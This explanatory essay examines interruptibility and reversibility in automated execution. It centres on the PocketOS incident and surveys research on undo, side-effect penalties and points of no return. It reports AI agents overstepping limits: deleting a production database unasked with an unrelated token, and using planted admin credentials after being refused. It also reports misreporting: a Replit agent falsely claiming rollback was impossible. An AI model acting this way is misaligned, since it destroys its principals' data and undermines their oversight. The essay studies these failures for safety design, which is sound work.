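# Interruptibility and reversibility as conditions for safe automated execution

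## How automated systems act and how people can intervene

In automated execution, a system carries out actions without a person performing each step. Such systems delete files, move money, steer vehicles and run other programs. The damage from a mistake depends heavily on reversibility, meaning that someone can put things back as they were, and interruptibility, meaning that someone outside the system can halt an action while it is under way. The concern is older than computers. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes that the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes as early as 1893. The concern has become pressing again with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, databases, browsers or machines, and companies now let agents work on the systems their business runs on.

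### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Anysphere's programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6.

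Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the following day. Without being asked to delete anything, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, a string of characters that identifies the account making a request, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete", and Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live production database, which customers depended on, and its backups. Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

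Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

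The deletion could be reversed. On Sunday Crane posted that the data had returned, and he and Cooper both said publicly that the restoration took thirty minutes once they were in touch, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The data came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps offsite against hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In Railway's own statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) was a little more cautious, describing the data as restored "apparently in full". We therefore have only Railway's word that the recovery was complete, though Crane, who had harshly criticized the company a day earlier, confirmed that the data was recovered.

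Some retellings of the case contain errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and Leib took Cursor for a Railway product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Anysphere and Anthropic among the developers and PocketOS as the company that deployed the agent. Smith (2026) makes a more consequential error in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, saying that the agent used an Amazon Web Services key, deleted the database and then went looking for the backups. Crane and Railway disagree about much else, but both describe one request, sent with a Railway token. There was therefore no gap between losing the database and losing the backups in which someone could have intervened, as Smith's version suggests might have been possible.

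### The parts of an automated action

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate four things that people tend to lump together as "the AI": the model; the harness, which is the ordinary software that gives the model context and tools and handles its credentials; the environment, where effects occur; and the person or institution that delegates the task. They write, "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." At PocketOS, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, the harness was Cursor, the environment was Railway's servers and everything stored on them, and PocketOS had delegated the task.

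A language model produces text, which becomes an action when other software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* documentation states that "The model never runs anything on its own". An application sends the model a message and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application reads that request, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model then either requests another operation or finishes. The line that destroyed PocketOS's database was at first only text, and Railway would never have received it if Cursor had discarded it.

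Whether a tool request can be inspected before it runs depends on whose software runs it. For most tools, the developer's own application runs the operation and can inspect the request first. Other tools, such as web search and one form of code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application is notified. The developer can disable these tools in advance but cannot review each use before it happens.

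*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how software interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into tool calls and ends with a concrete operation whose parameters may differ materially from what the person asked for. PocketOS is an example, since the request concerned staging but the operation affected production. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. That may be true, but a model composes such an explanation after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the command itself.

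Credentials determine whether the environment accepts an operation. Railway's servers checked the token, found it valid and ran the command, as they would have for a scheduled script. The two companies dispute whether PocketOS could have limited the damage by using a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens confined to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. The accounts are less contradictory than they look because they concern different kinds of limit. Crane wanted tokens limited by type of operation, so that one made for managing domains could not delete storage, while the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab listed are limited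 by where they work. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database, but one for managing the live service's domains would presumably have to work in production, in which case only a limit on operations would help.

Researchers have since deliberately reproduced cases of agents using stray credentials. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents restricted access to test databases and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. Among the trials in which a model came across the credential, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. These are small models, and the researchers made this narrower count after seeing their first results, so the rates are weak evidence about a model like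 the one at PocketOS, but the trials do show that the behaviour is not limited to that incident.

### Four moments at which people can intervene

The operator is the person or institution entitled to refuse, halt or reverse what a system does. PocketOS was the operator of its coding agent, and Railway was the operator of its own servers. The commit is the step at which a prepared action takes effect. In this case, it happened when Railway's servers carried out the deletion. An operator can refuse an action before the commit, halt it during execution, or undo it or compensate for it afterwards.

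PocketOS could have stopped the deletion on its side. The deletion was a terminal command, and by default Cursor requires the user to approve every terminal command, according to its *Agent Security* documentation. Users can turn this requirement off, and a mode named "Run Everything" skips all the safety checks. Crane did not say which setting PocketOS used, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone approved the command or Cursor ran it without asking. Requiring approval might not have saved the database, because the command identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and a person would have had to know that this code referred to production. Railway could also have stopped the deletion by holding the request until someone confirmed it (an "approval gate"), but its API had no such step.

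PocketOS had also put explicit safety rules into its project configuration, and the agent's explanation quoted a further rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. A stop or refusal is external when it works without the cooperation of the system it is meant to stop, as when a server rejects an agent's token. Written rules in an agent's instructions are not external, because the model reads them as text along with everything else, and they work only if the model follows them.

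Nobody could realistically have stopped the deletion once it began. Nine seconds was long enough to press a key, but nobody had a reason to, and once the request had reached Railway, closing Cursor would have stopped the agent but not the deletion. Other mistakes leave more time to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at an even pace, stopping it after fifty seconds would have saved about half of them.

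People rarely manage to stop automated systems, at least in the incidents that end up on record. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out, while incidents of economic and informational harm mostly lacked anyone with the authority to do so. A stop that comes early enough leaves no harm to record, so the 80 percent is not a failure rate for stopping.

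PocketOS recovered because its deletion could be undone, but only Railway could undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, whereas a deletion through the API took effect at once. The recovery itself took half an hour, but the right people took roughly two days to get in touch with each other. The same recovery was not available for every kind of loss. In a later thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the treatment PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", since Railway's snapshot guarded against the deletion of a whole volume.

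Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS deletion with two earlier ones. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database along with its automatic snapshots, and the data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered through a layer the agent could not reach. Three cases are too few to show that such recoveries are typical. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server and left the show unable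 to air.

On Saturday, Crane compensated for the lost bookings by helping to rebuild them as new records, which were close enough to the originals for his customers to hand over cars. The rebuilt records were incomplete. Some recent subscribers existed only in the payment system, which was still billing them, and he expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix. Sunday's recovery restored the database, but it could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. A single action can have some effects that are reversible and others that people can only compensate for.

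### The claim at issue

Without the offsite copy, which Crane did not know about when he wrote his post, PocketOS could have relied only on refusing or halting the deletion, and both failed. That possibility motivates the general thesis that automated execution is safe only if people can stop a mistake in time or correct it afterwards. An irreversible action, one that nobody can undo or compensate for at an acceptable cost, must therefore stay open to refusal or interruption from outside the system for as long as intervening can still change the outcome.

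An action is rejectable if someone outside the system can refuse it before the commit, and interruptible if they can halt it once it has begun. The point of no return is the last moment at which an available intervention can still prevent a given result. Designers partly control when that moment comes. After the incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to its API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), so if an agent sends the same command today, the customer has that long to cancel the deletion.

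Stopping a system can also be unsafe. A halted system should end up in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. A car that switches off in the fast lane is not in a safe state. The stop cost is everything lost by stopping at a given moment, including abandoned work, interrupted service and any harm the halt causes. Even a harmless pause takes time, which helps explain why people who could approve every command their agent runs often choose not to.

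## Reversibility: when an action can be undone

Database engineers had to define undoing precisely long before AI agents existed, because a computer can crash halfway through a bank transfer. They group operations into a transaction, a set of reads and writes that should take effect as a whole or not at all. While the transaction runs, the system logs the old values. If something goes wrong before the commit, the system restores those values in a step called a rollback. After the commit, engineers normally treat the transaction as permanent.

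Rollback works only if no other transaction has used the new values. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that if a second transaction has read a value and acted on it, restoring the old value doesn't undo what the second transaction did. The system would have to cancel that transaction too, then every transaction that had read its results, and so on. Databases usually avoid this by hiding new values from other transactions until the one that wrote them commits.

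When a transaction lasts for hours or days, hiding its intermediate results until it commits can delay other transactions for a long time. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which each commit separately. The programmer also writes matching compensating transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on, to undo the steps. The system then guarantees that either all the steps run, or the steps up to some Tⱼ run and the compensations follow in reverse order, from Cⱼ back to C₁. Their example is a customer reserving seats on several flights. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the customer's booking makes it 41, and three other people then book. Restoring the old count of 40 would erase the three later bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one instead, leaving 43.

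Compensation requires a judgment about what is good enough. Korth and colleagues describe a customer returning goods to a shop. By then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Nothing in the database determines whether the shop should give a refund or store credit, cancel the supplier's order, or keep the customer on the list.

An action is reversible if a named party can restore the prior state within a stated time and cost, leaving nothing important changed. If nobody can do that but a further action, such as a refund, can make the effects acceptable, the action is only compensable. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

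### Two classifications of agent actions

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what an agent can do when its user changes the instructions partway through a task. They separate the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, and sort actions by their effect on the world. In the definitions below, exec(a) is the change that action a makes, id is the change that leaves everything as it was, and ∘ combines two changes, applying the one on the right first.

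- Idempotent (I): the action does not modify the world. Formally, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a). Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible (R): there is an action a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id. Creating a file and then deleting it is an example.
- Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a further action comp(a) leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. Examples are following an email with a correction, or cancelling a ticket for a fee.
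- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula for idempotent actions is weaker than the description beside it. It requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition, since a second deletion changes nothing, but the file is still gone. Taken literally, the formula would put the PocketOS deletion in the safest class. The condition that matches the description is exec(a) ≡ id, so the action must change nothing. The formula for reversible actions is stricter than its example, in which a newly created file is deleted. Deleting the file restores the earlier state only if no file of that name existed before. If the new file replaced an old one, deleting it doesn't bring the old one back.

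Zhai and colleagues then prove a proposition about what happens when an earlier action conflicts with the user's new instructions. Correcting an idempotent action adds no overhead, correcting a reversible one adds the overhead of running its inverse, and correcting a compensable one adds overhead that no algorithm can avoid. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof follows directly from the definitions and adds little to them, but developers can use the result to see where to look for improvement. For example, an agent with a better planner still cannot unsend an email, but a mail tool that holds each message for a minute can make sending reversible during that minute.

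They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with twelve tools, nine of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio of 0.75. From this they derive a minimum for the expected number of costly actions in a run of n steps, (1 − ratio) × n. For this agent, the minimum is three in a run of twelve steps. The formula holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, because a payment tool that it never calls produces no actions to compensate for.

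In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort individual tool calls into five classes. They assume that the call does what the agent asked, so the scheme does not cover malfunctions.

| Class | What recovery takes | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that the acting party controls and no outsider has observed | Reversible |
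| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Compensable or irreversible |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and the like | Irreversible |

Exact restoration has three requirements in this scheme. First, someone must have recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. This last requirement resembles Korth and colleagues' concern with transactions whose results others have read. PocketOS did not meet the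 second requirement because it could not write its data back without Railway's staff, so for PocketOS the deletion was R3 at best.

The two schemes treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent message compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it achieves very little if the email sent a confidential contract to the wrong address. Both emails use the same tool, which is a reason to doubt any single label for "send email".

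### Undone by whom, by when, at what cost

Undoing an action always leaves some changes behind. Restoring a file, for example, uses electricity and adds a line to a log. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time flows. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, helps to explain why the word is still useful. He studied how writers on sustainable development and the precautionary principle use it, and distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each sense, he identified what it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The sense that matters for automated systems is partly evaluative, because someone has to decide which of the remaining changes are important.

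A claim that an action is reversible is incomplete unless it specifies who can reverse it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so the robot is stuck, but a person can pick the object up in a few seconds.

The time limit for undoing an action can be very short. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a tool changed a row in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. SQL, the language of such databases, has a ROLLBACK command that undoes uncommitted changes. But the tool committed each change before returning its answer, so an agent using it never had an open transaction to roll back.

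Cost includes more than the work of restoring. At PocketOS, reaching the people who could restore the data took far longer than restoring it.

Finally, whether an action counts as undone depends on how one describes the state. Waghmare and Sufi compared SQLite databases by their tables and rows, ignoring how the file was laid out on disk. By that description, creating a table and then dropping it usually restored the original state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal bookkeeping table, which remained, empty, after the drop. Few users would care, but a program that checks for an exact match would report a difference. Waghmare and Sufi class table creation as compensable partly for this reason.

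Their browser tests show that closing a tab can't be classified by reversibility without knowing the browser, the page and what the user had typed. They typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but was lost in Safari. In a rich text editor, which allows formatting, it was lost in all three. When the page saved every keystroke locally, the text came back in all three.

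### Messages, passwords and other people's work

Suppose an agent posts a message in a shared channel and deletes it after a colleague has read it. Deletion restores the channel, but the colleague still knows what the message said. If nobody had read it, deletion might count as true restoration. Waghmare and Sufi assign class R4 in both cases, which is sensible when the sender can't reliably tell whether anyone read the message. They are more lenient about side effects. They classify an edit that happens to send a notification by the edit alone, and concede that clearer guidance is needed on distinguishing intended disclosure from incidental notification.

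A leaked password is easier to remedy than most other leaked secrets. The disclosure can't be undone, but the owner can change the password, which makes the leaked one worthless. If that happens before anyone uses it, the compensation is close to complete. If someone has already used it, what they did must be assessed separately. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would still put the leak in R4, because the most severe effect of a call determines its class and a leak is a disclosure. That seems too coarse for passwords, although a leaked medical record does belong in R4 because the patient can't make the disclosed information worthless.

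Even reading can remove an option. Both classifications put ordinary reads in their mildest class, yet *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which reading a piece of information makes a change the agent needs to make impossible for the rest of the task. Similarly, a referee who looks up the author of an anonymous manuscript can no longer review it blind. If the referee were an agent, deleting the author's name from its context would help only if nobody else had registered the lookup.

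Software teams should worry most about an undo that works perfectly but destroys somebody else's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, sometimes followed by a later edit from another writer, and tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit. One restored the whole file from a copy, one restored it only if nobody had changed it since, and one merged the versions to remove only the agent's edit. With no later edit, all three restored the original exactly. When the other writer had changed a separate paragraph, restoring the copy erased that writer's work in all four test files, the same problem as in the airline seat example 39 years earlier. The conditional restore left the file unchanged, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits fell on the same line, the conditional restore and the merge both stopped and left the decision to a person.

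Database tables have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table, a second writer added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table along with the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing its state before the action and after the undo would have shown a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

Git is the program most developers use to record versions of their code, and a commit adds changes to a project's history. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put a Git commit in R1, with a documented undo called a soft reset. For an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything they measured. For a commit made during a merge, it restored the files and history but not the markers recording that a merge was in progress. If a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, an undo that stepped back by one removed the contributor's commit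 from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this mistake.

With preparation, an action could also be easier to undo than its severe label implied. SQLite's write tool had a draft label of R4 because its changes commit immediately. But when the experimenters saved the old value beforehand, a reverse update restored the row, even if someone had since edited a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the reverse update found no match and left the newer value in place.

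These were small tests on local files, with two test cases for each Git and SQLite scenario. The writers took turns, so the tests did not cover two writers acting at once. The results do not measure how often undo fails in practice, but they establish that the existence of an undo command is poor evidence that a given action is reversible.

An accurately restored state can also be the wrong one to continue from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent with two saved versions of a document: an older one that passed a required check and a newer one that failed it. After a crash, software that restores the latest version will bring back the one that failed. If the agent later repairs it, neither the accuracy of the restoration nor the quality of the final document will show that the software restored the wrong version. Repeating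 the interrupted step is also risky. For example, a payment request that seemed to fail may have gone through, so sending it again could cause a duplicate payment.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4, the most severe class, therefore contains about a fifth of all the tools and more than half of the 203 that change anything.

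This does not mean that a fifth of what agents do is irreversible, because the registry counts tools, not calls, and an agent may read a thousand files for every message it sends. A tool's base label also reflects the broadest thing it can do, so a database tool that can erase everything gets a severe label even if a particular call adds one row. Conditional rules then lower the class for some recognizably narrow uses. The labels are also drafts, which the two authors wrote with AI assistance.

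Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft ratings for 75 tools, were more severe for 67 and were less severe for six. This was far from an independent check, because he is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The 51 percent agreement is therefore not an accuracy rate, as he and his coauthor say.

The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but the review gave that rating to only two tools in the whole sample. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change, who can perform the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. If stricter assumptions leave so few tools in the class, exact restoration may be much rarer among agents' tools than the draft suggests. One assisted review can't settle that, but it is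 a reason to ask for evidence whenever a vendor describes an action as fully reversible.

The protocol already lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these marks as advisory. Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks on 481 tools into their own classes, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of them. Some disagreement was inevitable because the marks can't show that an action is compensable, so a refund policy, a cancellation fee or a 48-hour window has to be written down somewhere else.

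### Measuring reversibility for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Robots and game-playing programs trained this way encounter far more situations than anyone could label by hand, so researchers looked for ways to calculate whether an action can be undone or to have the agent learn this itself.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of its environment, x, to another, y:

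R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to reach y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ equals 1, R is the probability that the best policy ever reaches y. If γ is smaller, slower routes score lower, so R also depends on how long it takes to reach y.

An obvious penalty is 1 − R(current state; old state), which grows as the old state becomes harder to reach from the current one. Krakovna and colleagues show that this fails on a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. A box on the right can be pushed back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of it, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement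 in either case. The penalty is therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent takes the short path. The penalty is also the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent has put out of reach, compared with a baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The current state is s, the baseline is s′, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. For example, a room with two vases has four states if we ignore the agent's own position: both vases intact, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. From the intact room, the agent can reach all four. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one, so the penalty is 0.75. In the box grid, pushing the box into the corner rules out every arrangement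 with the box elsewhere, so it carries a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. This gives the agent a reason to take the longer path.

The measure increases with the amount of damage, though rather weakly in this example. Its value for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so it is less than twice as high for a hundred broken vases as for one.

The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, from its reward. With a suitable weight, an agent crossing a room will walk around the vase. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs at that weight, because it cannot earn the reward otherwise.

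The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test, it takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and project both cases forward to catch delayed damage. Restoring an entire file from an old copy makes the same mistake as the starting-state baseline, since it treats everyone else's changes as damage.

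Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this by a scaling term and subtract it, with a weight, from the reward. The idea is that an action which spoils many arbitrary goals will probably also spoil the goal that the designers meant to specify. In the box grid, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the box in the corner.

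The absolute value bars in the formula penalize the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its off-switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Their simplest version still failed the off-switch test because a single-step comparison misses most of a delayed effect.

Both methods measure what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on teaching neural networks to care for others, criticises attainable utility preservation because the futures it protects are the agent's own options. If an agent locks a user out of an account while keeping its own access, the user has lost the account, but the agent may have lost nothing because it could let the user back in at any time.

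Agents can also learn from experience which actions are reversible. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to do a task and one to return to the start. Before each action, the agent estimates how likely the return policy is to succeed afterwards. If the estimate is too low, it abandons the action and goes back. In a small grid, raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets needed by 78 percent, without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. The method calls a state irreversible when the return policy has failed a set number of times, though there may be a way back that the agent has not yet found.

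Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated whether an action can be undone from the order of events. In a recording of a room, a broken vase always appears after the intact one, but an open door can appear before or after a closed one. They trained a model to put pairs of events in order. If the state after an action almost always comes later than the state before it, the score is close to 1 and the action is probably irreversible. A score near one half means there is no fixed order, so the agent can presumably go back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out in *Learning to Undo* that the recordings come from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent has never closed a door, opening it will look irreversible even though it can be undone.

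Sorstkins and colleagues instead track how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps, and they add a rollback that puts the agent back where it was after a bad move. In a simple grid with a cliff, the two methods together reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, which takes no effort and works perfectly in a simulated grid. The experiment shows how valuable a reliable undo would be, but it assumes that undo is reliable, which the Git and SQLite tests put in doubt.

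These calculations are hard to apply to agents built on language models. Nobody can list every state of a company's servers or work out the best policy from each one. Several papers from 2026 cite relative reachability as a precedent, including Waghmare and Sufi's and *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors. Waghmare and Sufi, however, rely on declared labels rather than the formula. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the calculated values with scores from any source, such as a smaller model. Waghmare and Sufi describe POLAR as a system that looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed call and blocks the proposed call if its reversibility score is too low.

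*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes the list of irreversible actions as given and tries to bound the probability that an agent triggers one at any time before its task ends. The method uses logs of agents' behaviour and treats the language model as replaceable, since companies swap models every few months. The researchers built a filter from the logs of a simple scripted agent and tested it on that agent and three language models. The bound covers only the actions on the list, so it would not count a deletion that someone had wrongly marked as reversible.

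## The point of no return: when intervening stops working

Refusing, halting or reversing an action works only until the point of no return, which depends on both the outcome to prevent and the interventions available. Suppose a clerk addresses a parcel of confidential files to the wrong person. The clerk can take it out of the mail tray until the courier collects it, and the courier company can redirect it until the driver hands it over. To keep the wrong person from reading the files, the clerk has until collection if acting alone, or until delivery with the courier company's help. To keep the files inside the building, the clerk has only until collection, with or without the company's help. When several interventions could each prevent an outcome, the point of no return is the latest of their deadlines.

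Harm may come much later than the point of no return. A train driver who brakes too late to stop before a fallen tree has passed that point even though the train is still undamaged. The absence of damage is therefore poor evidence that there is still time to act.

### The timing condition

To stop an action, a person or device has to detect the trouble and decide to stop, the order has to reach the equipment, and the equipment has to come to a halt. The stop succeeds only if

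detection time + decision time + transmission time + halting time ≤ time available

where the time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point of no return. The clock starts at the first sign because nobody can respond to a fault that has not shown itself. If the first sign comes after the point of no return, no response is fast enough.

In this formula, the point of no return is the moment by which the halt must have taken effect. Some engineers instead define it as the moment by which stopping must begin, so only detection, decision and transmission have to fit before it, and the halting time comes after. Anyone who mixes the two definitions will count the halting time twice or leave it out.

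### Takeoff and V1

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either brake or continue the takeoff. Braking works early in the run, but later there is too little runway left to stop. V1 is the speed that separates these cases. *Abbreviations and symbols*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), defines it as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop within the calculated distance. V1 is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue after an engine failure and still reach the required height by the end of the takeoff distance.

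V1 therefore marks when stopping must begin, so the pilot has to decide before then. For this reason, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that calling V1 "the decision speed" is misleading. "Takeoff decision speed" was once the official definition. Lacagnina (2011) wrote in *High Time to Redefine V1* that the FAA had abandoned it 13 years earlier, but that the FAA and accident investigators in several countries were still using it. He suspected that the old name contributed to accidents but offered no data.

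Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Takeoff speeds*, V1 cannot be lower than the speed at which the engine fails plus the speed gained while the pilot recognizes the failure and reacts. The FAA guide puts the time allowed for this at one second or more. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet per second, so two further seconds of hesitation use up 400 to 600 feet of runway. The official stopping distance is typically 400 to 600 feet longer than test pilots need, but that margin is meant to give an ordinary crew time to apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes, not extra time to decide.

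One second may be enough to recognize a clear engine failure, but many warnings are vaguer. In one accident the guide describes, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots. They began to stop four to eight seconds later, just after V1. The aircraft reached 158 knots, ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots and stopped with its nose in a swamp. Investigators found that two tires had failed. Only about a fifth of the 97 recorded overruns between 1959 and 2003 began with an engine failure or engine warning. The others followed tire failures, noises, steering trouble and other problems that a crew may need longer to interpret.

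In 55 percent of those overruns, the crew began to stop after V1. We can't infer from this how often a stop after V1 fails, because the 97 cases exclude aircraft that stopped on the runway. An aircraft at the heaviest weight the runway permits has no room for a stop begun after V1. A lighter aircraft could stop from a higher speed, but few airlines give their pilots that figure. According to the guide, crews should treat V1 as a limit no matter how much runway seems to remain, unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. On many takeoffs, crews therefore reach the official limit before the physical one. They give up some stops that would have worked, but they can read the limit from an instrument, and stopping from high speed is itself dangerous.

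### The Space Shuttle on the launch pad

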